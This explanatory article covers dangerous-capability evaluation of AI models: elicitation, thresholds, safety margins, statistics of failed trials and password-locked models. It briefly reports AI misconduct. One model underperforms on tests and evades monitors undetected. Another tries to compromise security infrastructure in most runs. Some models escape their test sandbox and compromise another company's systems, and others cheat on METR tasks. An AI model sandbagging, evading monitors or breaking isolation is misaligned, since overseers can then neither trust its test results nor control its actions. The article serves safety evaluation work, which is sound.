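# Capability elicitation and deployment thresholds: testing AI systems for dangerous abilities safely

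## What capability elicitation and deployment thresholds are

Capability elicitation means getting the best performance an AI system can give, through better prompts, tools, repeated attempts or further training. A deployment threshold is a level of capability at which a developer must either add stronger safeguards before releasing a system or delay the release. Since 2023, the large AI companies and some governments have combined the two to guide release decisions. Testers try to get a new model's best performance on a dangerous task, or on a harmless substitute for it, and the developer compares the result with a threshold set in advance. These tests, called dangerous-capability evaluations, assess whether an AI system can do something that could cause severe harm, such as breaking into a power company's network or guiding an amateur through making a biological weapon.

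Ordinary AI benchmarks are mostly used to rank models, so a score that is slightly too low does little harm. But on a dangerous-capability evaluation, a score that is too low can lead a company to release a dangerous system without safeguards, so evaluators put much of their work into elicitation.

### From the end of training to release

Suppose a company has just trained a large language model and wants to sell access to it. Its safety staff start from a harm they fear, such as a customer with an undergraduate degree in biology using the model to produce a known pathogen. With outside biologists, they go through the steps that person would have to take and mark the ones where untrained people usually fail. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from an association of AI developers called the Frontier Model Forum, calls these "bottlenecks". Hands-on laboratory skill is one example.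 If the model cannot get a novice past a step that the attack requires, the novice cannot complete the attack, however well the model does elsewhere.

Next the staff choose tests. They cannot have the model help someone grow a pathogen to see whether it works, so they look for a substitute task, a harmless one on which success should predict success on the dangerous task. One candidate is working out why an experiment with a harmless microbe failed. Tests also differ in how much effort they take and how much they prove. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes three tiers of effort. The first uses question sets graded by another AI model and takes a few days. If the answers look worrying, experts spend a week or two trying to get dangerous help out of the model by hand. The most thorough tier takes several weeks and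 may include an uplift trial, an experiment comparing people who have an AI system with people who do not.

If the staff had feared hacking instead, they would have run the model as an agent, working over many steps with tools such as a browser or a command line. These tests run in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to limit what the model can affect. Some use a cyber range, a simulated computer network for testing hacking ability. In a common exercise, testers hide a "flag" on a target computer, and the agent scores by finding it.

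Suppose the biology test has 200 questions, and working virologists get 60 per cent of them right. The company sets its threshold at 60 because it reasons that a model below expert level cannot stand in for an expert. It also keeps a safety margin, a gap between the measured score and the threshold that allows for error and later progress. With a margin of 15 points, the company must act on any score above 45. Testers first put the questions plainly to the finished product, and it scores 28. They then take a version that does not refuse, give it a search engine and let it work longer on each question, and it scores 49. The 21-point difference is an elicitation gap, the difference between what a test showed and what better elicitation would show. In a real case, nobody knows how large this gap is until someone closes part of it with better elicitation. A company that stopped after the first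 run would have released the model without adding safeguards.

With a score of 49, the company can pay for an uplift trial, hoping to show that the score overstates how much the model would help a real novice. It can release the model with safeguards, which are measures that stop people from using a released system's dangerous capabilities, such as refusals trained into the model, filters on questions and answers, and limits on who gets access. Or it can hold the model back until good enough safeguards exist. The company has fewer options with an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and alter, because a downloader can train the refusals away and the company cannot recall the files. Companies tend to separate testing from decision-making. For example, under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards and the company's leadership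 approves or rejects them.

OpenAI went through the whole sequence in public in 2026 with GPT-6 Astra. In early August the company said it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability, so it slowed the model's development until it had suitable safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the tests that followed. Astra scored 100 per cent on a benchmark of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that those flaws might have been in the model's training data, so its staff built a new set from 20 flaws that had become public more recently. Experts also tested the model against a well-protected browser and operating system. By 1 September the company had concluded that Astra met its "Critical" threshold. It released the model two days later with added safeguards, and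 at first allowed only a small group of testers to use it for advanced security work.

### Capability and propensity

The imaginary company's score of 49 concerns capability, which is what a system can do when someone tries hard to get it to. Capability differs from propensity, which is what a system tends to do in ordinary use. For example, a locksmith has the capability to open most front doors but little propensity to open them without permission.

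In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) wanted developers to test for both capability and propensity, which they called alignment. But their rule of thumb for danger considers only capability. Developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be sufficient to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that the model itself uses them harmfully.

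There are good reasons to focus on capability more than propensity. Where the fear is misuse, the customer supplies the intent and will try to get around the model's good habits. Propensity is also much harder to establish. One clean success shows that a model can do something, but showing that it will not requires testing every kind of setting in which it might. Shevlane and colleagues expected comprehensive alignment tests to be the hardest to build. They give the example of a language agent that says it does not object to being shut down, which is poor evidence of whether it would prevent a shutdown if it could. A model that recognises a test might also behave well only until the test ends.

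That last worry also applies to capability tests, because a model could fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when the company pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could underperform in tests without being detected. A high score is therefore stronger evidence that a model has a capability than a low score is that it lacks one.

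Propensity has begun to matter more as companies let agents act with less supervision. OpenAI gave its models some of the hardest tasks from a hacking test, in a simulated environment where they could try to compromise the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving the task. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56 per cent of runs, while OpenAI recorded no attempts by its successor, Astra. The company now also requires an alignment evaluation before its own staff may use such a model, and its *Managing frontier AI risk* includes alignment testing in its account of internal deployment. But OpenAI cautions in the change log of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. Shevlane and colleagues foresaw much the same difficulty, which makes capability a firmer basis for a threshold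 than propensity.

### How testers bring out a model's best performance

Prompting a model and giving it tools are the easiest ways to elicit its capabilities. OpenAI introduced the language model GPT-3 in 2020, but many months passed before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step could raise its performance significantly, without any change to the model. Shevlane and colleagues describe this as a case of a capability that the research community had not known about. Testers also build software around a model, called scaffolding, that lets it search the web, run code, keep files and recover from its own errors.

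Repeated attempts help because an attacker may need to succeed only once. If a model succeeds with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that succeeds once in twenty tries looks weak on a single run, but its chance of at least one success in fifty tries is about 92 per cent. Real attempts are seldom fully independent, since a model often fails in the same way each time. Repeated attempts help most when the attacker can tell a success from a failure. A hacker knows immediately whether a break-in worked, while a novice with fifty different laboratory protocols may not know which one is right.

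More computing time means letting the model work longer on a single attempt. Current models can reason at length before they answer, so a test at the default setting can miss abilities that a customer would get at the highest setting. OpenAI's policy is to test at its highest settings, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve company policies by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems.

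Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of data. Testers use it to remove refusals and to improve the skill being tested with examples from the field. It requires more of testers, who need either the model's parameters or a special interface to them. METR considers it especially relevant where customers can fine-tune a model themselves, and useful for anticipating what could happen if someone stole the parameters. Elicitation of any kind can make a model look more dangerous than it is if testers tune their methods on the same questions they later score. The AI Security Institute keeps separate sets of tasks for tuning and scoring.

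How much effort to put into elicitation depends on which attackers the developer is worried about. The Frontier Model Forum advises testers to match what a realistic attacker could achieve given their money, skill and alternatives, which is far less for a lone novice than for a state. The AI Security Institute wrote that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to elicit as much as a well-motivated actor could. Elicitation methods also improve after a model is released, so OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model can do, and the Forum suggests leaving room for better techniques or giving each result an expiry date.

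Testers often do this work on a version of the model with its safeguards switched off, because a refusal is evidence about the safeguards and reveals little about the model's abilities. A model might score close to zero on weapons questions because it declines to answer them, yet still give the answers to anyone who finds a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around the refusals. The AI Security Institute therefore asks companies for a "helpful only" version, which lacks the training to refuse, and for the means to turn other protections on and off. By testing the model with and without its safeguards, testers can judge how dangerous its abilities are and, separately, whether the safeguards work. The drawback is that the testers hold a system more dangerous than the one the public will get.

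### Where the practice came from

ARC Evals, the group that later became METR, ran the first tests. It examined OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude before their wider release to see whether either model could acquire resources and spread copies of itself without human help. Soon afterwards, in May 2023, Shevlane and colleagues, 21 authors from three leading AI companies and several universities and research institutes, published a general plan for testing. Developers would test a model during training, before release and afterwards, and use the results to help decide whether to continue training, whether to release the model and how well to guard it. Shevlane and colleagues also warned that the testing has its own hazards.

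Anthropic published the first company policy in September 2023, and OpenAI (2025) dates its own framework to December of that year. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* called the same approach "responsible capability scaling": a company sets its thresholds in advance, commits to specific measures at each one, and is prepared to pause if those measures are not in place. The British institute began building its testing team in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, took its present name in February 2025, and agreed to test jointly with its American counterpart. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish policies of this kind. METR counted twelve published policies by December 2025. Nine had capability thresholds but only seven addressed elicitation, so some companies had set thresholds without saying how hard they would try to draw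 out a model's abilities before measuring them. The policies are still changing, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026.

### Testing safely, and testing other kinds of system

To find out accurately whether a model has a dangerous ability, testers build the most capable and least guarded version of it, give it tools and set it a task close to the one they fear. This testing can itself cause harm. OpenAI acknowledged in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that in 2026 its models, while being tested with reduced safeguards, got past their isolation and compromised systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Written test materials are also a risk. Someone else could train a model on a set of questions about weapons, which makes the set an information hazard, meaning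 true information whose spread could help someone cause harm. Testers therefore need ways to find out whether a system could do severe harm without causing that harm themselves or equipping someone else to cause it.

The practice also developed around models that take instructions in words, and it is an open question whether it works for image generators, driving systems, robots and biological design models. Biological design models are trained on DNA, RNA or protein data and predict or generate biological sequences. They do not converse, so a tester cannot draw out their abilities by rewording a question, and often only a laboratory test can show whether a sequence they generate would function. The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers may exempt models trained with little computing power from these assessments, but names models trained mainly on biological sequences as a possible exception.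 G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, conceded in its policy that there is less research on how to evaluate such tools.

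## How a test result supports a threshold

The imaginary company that drew its line at 45 had to act when its model scored 49. If the model had scored 40, the company would have released it without extra safeguards, reasoning that it could not give a novice much help. A success shows that a model can do at least what it has just done. But the company needs several further premises to conclude from a failure that the model cannot do a task, because the failure shows only that it did not do the task this time.

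### What a success proves

If an agent breaks into a test machine, there is little doubt that it has the skill to do so. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, call this a lower bound on capability, since the model can do at least this much and perhaps more. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) says it is widely accepted in the field that tests give only a lower bound.

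Testers still have to check that the success was genuine, because a model may have memorised the answer or exploited a flaw in the scoring. In November 2025 METR measured the "time horizon" of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model. A model's time horizon is how long a human expert needs for tasks that the model completes in 50% of its attempts. METR counted cheating runs as failures and arrived at 2 hours 42 minutes. Counting them as successes would have given 3 hours 50 minutes.

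A genuine success may not carry over to other settings either. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a model that answers 60 per cent of a standard set of hacking questions will probably do about as well on further questions from that set, but it may not do as well against real targets, which are not drawn from the set.

### From a failure to "it cannot"

Engineers in aviation and nuclear power write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) outlined such a case for a model that is supposedly too weak to help hackers. They call this an inability argument.

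The developer begins with a specific harm. In an example from Goemans and colleagues, a technically competent person with no hacking expertise uses the model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. They advise starting with the least demanding scenarios, because a model that cannot help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. The developer then picks substitute tasks, here one set of capture-the-flag exercises for finding weaknesses and another for exploiting them. Goemans and colleagues set the passing score at the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", the next tier of attacker above a novice, so the developer has to find out how novices and apprentices score without the model. If the model falls short of that score, the developer concludes that it cannot raise a novice to the level of an apprentice, and therefore that this scenario poses no unacceptable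 risk.

That reasoning holds only if the testers drew out as much of the model's ability as a misuser would. When the misuser is a state, Goemans and colleagues want testers to keep refining prompts, tools and fine-tuning until further rounds bring little improvement. Even that may not be enough, because a state may have a private collection of software flaws and could fine-tune the model on better examples than the testers have.

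The tasks must also be good substitutes for the real harm. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) observes that a failure is evidence of safety only if nobody could cause the harm without being able to do the substitute task. For example, a model might fail a test of troubleshooting experiments and still be of real help to an attacker who could follow a route that needs no such troubleshooting. For a success to be evidence of danger, the task has to be hard enough that a model which passes could probably help with the real harm. A test can meet the first condition without meeting the second. A model that fails a basic virology exam is unlikely to be much use to a bioterrorist, but passing the exam is little evidence that a model would be. Trials with people are the main way to find out whether a substitute task predicts real harm.

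Finally, the model must not have deliberately underperformed. This is hard for testers to check because deliberate failure and inability can produce the same wrong answers.

Barnett and Thiergart add the premise that testers have thought of every important route to harm. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, also require that the model stay incapable for as long as it is in use, even as it learns or people modify it. This is hard to meet for an open-weight model, which anyone can keep training for years. The Frontier Model Forum notes that testers usually examine one model at a time, but an attacker could use one model for ideas and another for the practical details.

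A conclusion can be doubtful even when each premise seems sound by itself. A developer that is 90 per cent sure of each of three independent premises can be only about 73 per cent sure that all three hold, and with five such premises the figure falls to 59 per cent. Goemans and colleagues treat each claim in their template as either true or false, and suggest attaching probabilities as a next step.

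### How much a run of failures proves

If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k. When p is 2 per cent, that chance is 18 per cent for ten tries and 87 per cent for a hundred. A tester who stops after ten tries will therefore usually record no successes, even though an attacker who makes a hundred will usually succeed at least once.

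A tester who has seen only failures can use the number of attempts to put an upper limit on p. The usual method is to find the largest p that would still produce n failures in a row 5 per cent of the time. The chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n, and setting this equal to 0.05 gives p of about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After a hundred failures in a row, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) applies the rule to tests that try to provoke harmful answers. A model that gives none in response to 520 prompts may still have a true rate of up to 0.57 per cent, or one in 174.

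Together, the two formulas show that the tester needs many more trials than the attacker has tries. A hundred clean trials cannot rule out a success rate of 3 per cent, at which an attacker who makes a hundred tries has a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. To show that this attacker's chance is no more than 5 per cent, the tester needs about 58 clean trials for each try, or some 5,800 in all.

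Rare abilities are even harder to rule out. Kaur calculates that a tester can rule out a rate of one in a hundred, at the same 95 per cent standard, with 299 clean trials, but needs 29,956 to rule out one in ten thousand. The largest of the eight public test sets that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 questions.

Trials provide less evidence when they are not independent. Test writers often produce many prompts from a few templates, and a model tends to treat similar prompts alike. Kaur uses a standard correction that divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between answers within a template. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The 520 prompts then count as about 153 independent trials, and the upper bound rises from 0.57 per cent to roughly 2 per cent. By Kaur's count, an expert who sends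 a hundred prompts, each shaped by the answer to the last, has run only one trial and has to start over to run a second.

A single value of p may also describe a set of tasks badly. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports GPT-5's results on tasks that take human experts between 90 minutes and three hours, which is close to the model's time horizon. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of these tasks, always failed on another third, and varied on the rest. More attempts would have helped only on the third where results varied, whereas ten attempts would solve nearly all the tasks if each had an even chance of success. Attackers therefore gain less from repeated attempts than the formula suggests. Testers also learn less from repeating a task, because even a hundred failures on it are weak evidence about other tasks.

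Testers can learn more by measuring how well their methods work than by adding trials. Kaur recommends using a positive control, a model already known to have the dangerous ability. Suppose a procedure brings out harmful behaviour in nine of ten dangerous models and one of ten acceptable ones. If it brings out none in a new model, the odds that the model is dangerous fall to a ninth of what they were, and three independent results like this cut the odds more than 700-fold. If the procedure instead brought out harmful behaviour in 85 per cent of acceptable models, one such result would cut the odds by only a third. Kaur finds that laboratories often build suitable reference models but almost never report how well their procedures work on them.

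### A safety margin with numbers

The imaginary company simply set aside 15 points as its safety margin. A developer can instead calculate a margin from the error and progress it expects. Suppose a model has a measured task length of 2 hours. The developer guesses that better elicitation could double this. It also expects capability to double every 4 months, and its next test is 3 months away. It multiplies these together:

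2 hours × 2 × 2^(3/4) ≈ 6.7 hours

The developer compares its threshold with the adjusted result of 6.7 hours, not the measured 2 hours. If the threshold is 10 hours, the model passes. The margin multiplies the measured result by about 3.4. Dividing the 10-hour threshold by 3.4 gives roughly 3 hours, so any future model that measures above that should set off the response planned for 10.

The table changes one factor at a time and leaves the others as they were.

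| Factor changed | New value | Length to compare with the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 6.7 hours |
| Measured task length | 52 minutes | 2.9 hours |
| Measured task length | 4.6 hours | 15.5 hours |
| Gain from better elicitation | none | 3.4 hours |
| Gain from better elicitation | factor of 4 | 13.5 hours |
| Doubling time | 6.5 months | 5.5 hours |
| Doubling time | 2 months | 11.3 hours |
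| Time to next test | 1 month | 4.8 hours |
| Time to next test | 6 months | 11.3 hours |
| Time to next test | 12 months | 32 hours |

All of these values are plausible. The two measured lengths come from ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), a reanalysis of METR's data which found that a systematic error in the human completion times could move a model's task length by a factor of 2.3 either way. The factor of 4 for elicitation is well below some of the gaps that experimenters have measured. METR (2026) puts the long-run doubling time at 196 days, about six and a half months, while its more recent trend is closer to four months. The 2-month figure looks extreme, but progress can speed up between tests. In November 2026, EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reported METR's estimate for a different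 measure of ability. If growth in task length also sped up 1.9-fold, a 4-month doubling time would shrink to about 2.1 months.

Errors in the same direction compound. If the factor for elicitation is 4, the doubling time is 2 months and the next test is half a year away, the same 2-hour measurement becomes 64 hours. A developer could defend either 6.7 hours or 64 hours with correct arithmetic, so an outsider who sees only the measured result and the threshold cannot tell how cautious the decision was.

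METR made a calculation of this kind for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, to judge whether OpenAI's next six months of development could produce a model able to automate AI research or survive on its own outside human control. From the measured 2 hours 42 minutes, it projected a worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. Four-month doubling alone would have given about 7 hours 40 minutes, but METR was deliberately pessimistic. It resampled its data many times, took a value near the top of the resulting range, and allowed for the possibility that OpenAI had had equally capable models in-house before the release. It judged that most other reasonable projections would stay below 20 hours, and that even 20 hours was too little for these dangers. It therefore called the risk low, provided the trend held.

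### Can tests show that an ability is absent?

Barnett and Thiergart think arguments like these require more from testing than it can provide. They argue that testing cannot establish an upper bound on a model's abilities, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether elicitation has reached the model's limit. They cite a case in which new software around an unchanged GPT-4 Turbo raised its success at exploiting one type of flaw from 5 to 71 per cent. On this view, a safety margin does not solve the problem, because the developer has to guess the size of an unmeasured gap between the new model's test results and its full abilities.

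But Barnett and Thiergart do not apply the objection equally to every danger. They accept that testers could, in principle, find whatever human attackers could find, which is enough when the danger is misuse. The testers would need an advantage, such as a version of the model without refusals and the freedom to fine-tune it, and the developer would have to stop attackers from stealing the parameters and gaining the same advantage. A model acting on its own against its developer's wishes, however, might use abilities that no tester had managed to bring out. Testers would therefore have to get close to the model's true limit, and they have no way to know whether they are close.

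Goemans and colleagues propose conservative thresholds, set low enough that a model would still not be dangerous if it improved unexpectedly after release. This is reasonable for hacking by amateurs, because testers have years of experience with how much new tools help. It is weaker for an ability that nobody has yet elicited from any model, because past gaps between what tests found and what models could later do are then a poor guide to the size of the next one. Barnett and Thiergart also want a safety margin, with red lines much more conservative than reliable tests would require. They and the defenders of testing therefore disagree mainly about whether a margin is enough on its own to justify a release decision.

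*Declare and Justify* proposes that regulators require each developer to publish the assumptions behind its tests and defend them to outside experts, and that development stop if the defence fails. *Frontier Lag* (2026) gives a reason for publishing the assumptions: a claim about a model's capabilities that doesn't say how testers elicited them is only a claim about one test configuration.

Readers of an evaluation report that discloses its assumptions can see which ones matter, but they still have to take some of the important ones on trust. METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max includes a table of the assumptions behind its conclusion and what OpenAI had told METR about each. Among other things, OpenAI stated that it had not artificially suppressed the relevant abilities, and that it had shared any elicitation technique known to improve performance drastically. METR had not verified these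 statements, and OpenAI reviewed the report before publication. A year later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep confidential information from other AI developers.

### Can tests forecast the next model?

Developers want warning before a model gains a dangerous ability, partly because the model can do harm inside the company before its release. They usually look for precursors, milder abilities that should appear first. For instance, a model will probably learn basic programming before it can hide a back door in complicated code. Barnett and Thiergart describe two ways this can fail. The precursor and the dangerous ability may both appear between one test and the next, or a single improvement may produce them at the same time. In their view,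 nobody can yet show, for any given danger, that a precursor must come first or how long the warning would last. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise concludes that researchers cannot reliably predict when AI systems will have particular capabilities.

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* discusses a forecast its writer made in January 2026, that the longest task length of any model would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. The best model at the time, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, measured about 5 hours. Its successor, released two and a half months after it, measured about 12 hours, and the writer soon judged the forecast too low. The successor also came close to METR's worst-case projection for OpenAI's models by April, which had seemed in November to leave a generous margin. That comparison is inexact because the model came from a different company and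 METR had since revised its set of tasks.

More frequent testing shortens the period that a forecast has to cover. In the worked example, testing monthly instead of every three months lowers the figure from 6.7 to 4.8 hours. But capability jumps when a company trains a new model, rather than rising steadily in a finished one, so a developer gains more by testing each new model, and versions of it partway through training, than by testing on a fixed schedule. Retesting an old model mainly detects improvements in elicitation.

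Thorough tests are too slow to run at every step, so developers use quicker ones to decide when fuller testing is needed. The Frontier Model Forum describes companies tracking simple measures during training, such as how well a model predicts scientific text, and starting fuller tests if these rise sharply. An unexpectedly low score can also prompt an investigation, since it may point to a broken test. A quick test is most reliable for this purpose when it is a strictly easier version of the thorough one, because a model that fails the easy version should fail the hard one too. General benchmarks don't support that inference, and the Forum acknowledges that nobody can yet reliably predict what a given gain on them means for real-world ability.

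Google DeepMind's policy sets "alert thresholds" below its danger levels, and the company may lower them or test more often if progress outpaces its safety buffer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades such policies, gave Google DeepMind half marks for elicitation because the company had not justified its assumption that its testers' efforts would match those of real attackers. If elicitation is weak, the company will be late to detect that a model has reached an alert threshold.

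These measures make a forecast less likely to fail unnoticed, but none of them can rule out a sudden jump. METR acknowledged that an algorithmic breakthrough or an unusually large increase in computing power could have made its own projection wrong. Under Barnett and Thiergart's proposed rule, a developer that could not justify assuming a steady trend would have to stop. METR instead stated explicitly that its conclusion depended on the trend. They disagree about who should bear the consequences of uncertainty, and better measurement alone will not settle that.

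Measurement has also become harder. METR now warns that readings above 16 hours are unreliable on its current tasks, so it could not directly confirm that a model had reached the 20 hours it used as a reference point in 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported that the abilities relevant to automating AI research were getting harder to measure as they grew. A developer can still set its alarm well below the highest level its tests can reliably measure, but once its models pass that alarm, it needs harder tests or a different kind of argument. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) anticipated that if progress continued, models would eventually cross the thresholds, and developers would then have to argue that a dangerous ability will not be used to cause unacceptable harm.

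## Experiments on how far tests understate ability

The safety margin in the worked example was based on a guess that better elicitation would double the length of the tasks the model could complete. Since 2023, researchers have tried to replace such guesses with measurements. They can measure how much a particular prompt, tool or round of training adds to a model's score, but not the full gap between that score and the model's maximum, because the maximum is unknown. They can also hide an ability in a model and see which methods reveal it.

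### Gains from prompts and tools, measured in training compute

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, collected published results on ways to improve a model after training. The results came from different benchmarks, and ten extra points on a maths test may not represent the same progress as ten on a test of general knowledge. Davidson and colleagues therefore converted each gain into compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. For example, if a model trained with compute C scores higher when it can use a web browser, C′ is the estimated compute needed to train a model that reaches the same score without one. The ratio C′/C is the "compute-equivalent gain". A gain of 5 means that the browser improved the score on that benchmark as much as using five times the training compute would have.

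"AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining" estimates how much more training compute would improve a model's results as much as an enhancement such as tool use does. It relies on published results rather than new experiments, and often gives only a minimum for the gain. For example, Toolformer, a small language model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and three other tools, beat GPT-3 on tests of facts, maths and dates. GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute, so matching the tools' benefit on those tests would have taken more than 20 times Toolformer's training compute.

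The table gives some of the estimates. The last column shows how many times more the model costs to run with the addition than without it.

| Addition | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five tools (Toolformer) | over 20 on facts, maths and dates | about 0.1% | 1× |
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | over 9 on many benchmarks | none | 10× |
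| A few solved examples in the prompt | over 26 on one language benchmark, less on others | none | 5× to 50× |
| Agent software | over 10 on a coding benchmark | none | about 80× |
| A second model that picks the best of 100 answers | over 26 on a maths benchmark | about 0.05% | 200× |
| Training to follow instructions (InstructGPT) | over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many other benchmarks | about 0.3% | 1× |

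Most of the additions Davidson and colleagues studied had a gain above 5, and the fine-tuning usually cost less than 1 per cent of the original training. Some additions cost less than 0.01 per cent, which for GPT-4 would be under $5,000, based on the estimate they cite of about $50 million for its training compute. People without the money to train a leading model can therefore still afford to improve one.

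These figures cannot be used directly as a safety margin, because five times the training compute does not let a model handle tasks five times as long. The gain from one addition also varies enormously between benchmarks, as InstructGPT shows. Davidson and colleagues were not highly confident in any single estimate, but they thought the estimates were informative as a group. Researchers tend to publish techniques that worked, which probably makes the typical gain look larger than it is. The large gains still matter to a safety tester, because an attacker will choose a technique that works. Many of the additions help only once a model is large enough, so a technique that did nothing for last year's model may be worth retrying on this year's. For these reasons, Davidson and colleagues suggested a safety margin, which they called a "safety buffer".

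### Hiding an ability and trying to recover it

Testers cannot tell how close they are to a model's limit, even when a new technique raises its score. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* by building models whose hidden abilities they already knew.

The experimenters began with a model that was good at a task, such as a coding model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They trained it to answer well when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate the answers of a much weaker model. Anyone testing the coding model without the password would conclude that it was bad at programming. The experimenters then tried to restore the skill by fine-tuning the model without the password, and compared its new score with its score when given the password. They did this for programming, maths, multiple-choice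 questions and explaining errors in code.

On tasks with long written answers, fine-tuning on a single good answer often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries much less information than a whole program. Training on one subject often recovered hidden performance in others, even when each subject had its own password.

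Poor examples worked much less well. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained the locked model on answers from Llama-7B, a weaker model, it outperformed Llama-7B but often stayed far below its score with the password, however many examples they added. They pointed out that this weakens the evidence from Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, in which the company fine-tuned the model on examples from an earlier Claude. Testers will face the same problem with any ability that exceeds what human experts can demonstrate.

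Testers without good examples can still use reinforcement learning if they can recognise a good answer. The model tries many answers, and training strengthens whatever succeeds. This recovered most of the hidden skill in programming and in explaining errors, but it worked less well in maths because the locked model seldom produced a correct answer to strengthen. The same problem would arise with a dangerous task that a model almost never completes.

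A password-locked model serves as a positive control, of the kind Kaur recommends, for an elicitation method. If the method fails to recover the hidden skill, testers know not to rely on it. If it succeeds, they know that it can recover an ability of that kind, but not whether it would miss other abilities in a new model, because the experiment works only for an ability that somebody has already measured. Full recovery means only that the model has matched the score it gets with the password. Tools or longer training might have raised the score further, and Greenblatt and colleagues limited the experiment to abilities that some prompt could reach.

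Abilities hidden by accident may also be harder to find than the ones locked in these experiments. The lock is a simple switch, and the experimenters had first trained most of the models to be especially good at the skill they were about to hide, which may have made it easier to bring back. They had also added the lock to models that were already trained. When they instead built some very small models with the lock in place from the start of training, these took two to four times as many examples to unlock, though the total was still small.

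### Standards for elicitation experiments

An ordinary model has no password, so its full ability is unknown, and experiments on it depend on comparing elicitation methods fairly. The British AI Security Institute (AISI) found that these methods were often inconsistent and carried over poorly to other models or tasks. In July 2025 it published *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, a summary of the checklist it had drawn up for its own staff. The checklist requires researchers to establish a suitable baseline, choose a specific type of analysis and run a small pilot study first.

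Testers also have to prevent data leakage, such as tuning and scoring a method on the same questions. For example, suppose a model's true success rate is 50 per cent, and a tester tries 20 equally good prompts, each on its own set of 100 questions. Chance typically moves each score up or down by about 5 points. The best of the 20 will score about 59 on average, so a tester who reports that score will claim a 9-point gain that does not exist. Scoring the chosen prompt on fresh questions removes the error.

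Researchers following the checklist find and fix glaring failures, and report methods that brought no improvement. AISI says reporting these methods helps avoid duplicated work. Reporting them also corrects the publication bias that makes estimates like those of Davidson and colleagues hard to interpret.

AISI also uses these experiments to represent attackers who differ in elicitation skill, subject knowledge and computing power. The size of an elicitation gap therefore depends on which attacker the testers assume.

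### Worst-case fine-tuning of an open-weight model

Before releasing the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tested how dangerous a well-funded attacker could make it. Developers of earlier open-weight models had mostly reported how often their models refused dangerous requests, even though anyone who downloads such a model can train the refusals away. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes how Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI tried to produce the most dangerous version of gpt-oss-120b.

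The experimenters imagined an attacker with expertise in machine learning, access to specialist data and millions of dollars for computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They then took the attacker's role, using OpenAI's own training methods. They trained away the model's refusals and made one version as capable as they could in biology, giving it a web browser, and another as capable as they could in hacking. They trained the hacking version on 264 capture-the-flag exercises and held back a set of professional-level exercises to score it.

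They mainly compared gpt-oss with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its "High" threshold. In biology, a model reaches High if it can give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. They also compared gpt-oss with three open-weight models that anyone could already download.

The biology training made a large difference on some tests. On one set of long-answer questions, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version outscored the experts. Some of that gain came from removing refusals and some from greater skill. On a test of finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, the fine-tuned model fell short of the expert baseline of 54 per cent, even after training aimed at that weakness. The fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and trailed it on the other three. On four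 more tests, run with the nonprofit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average.

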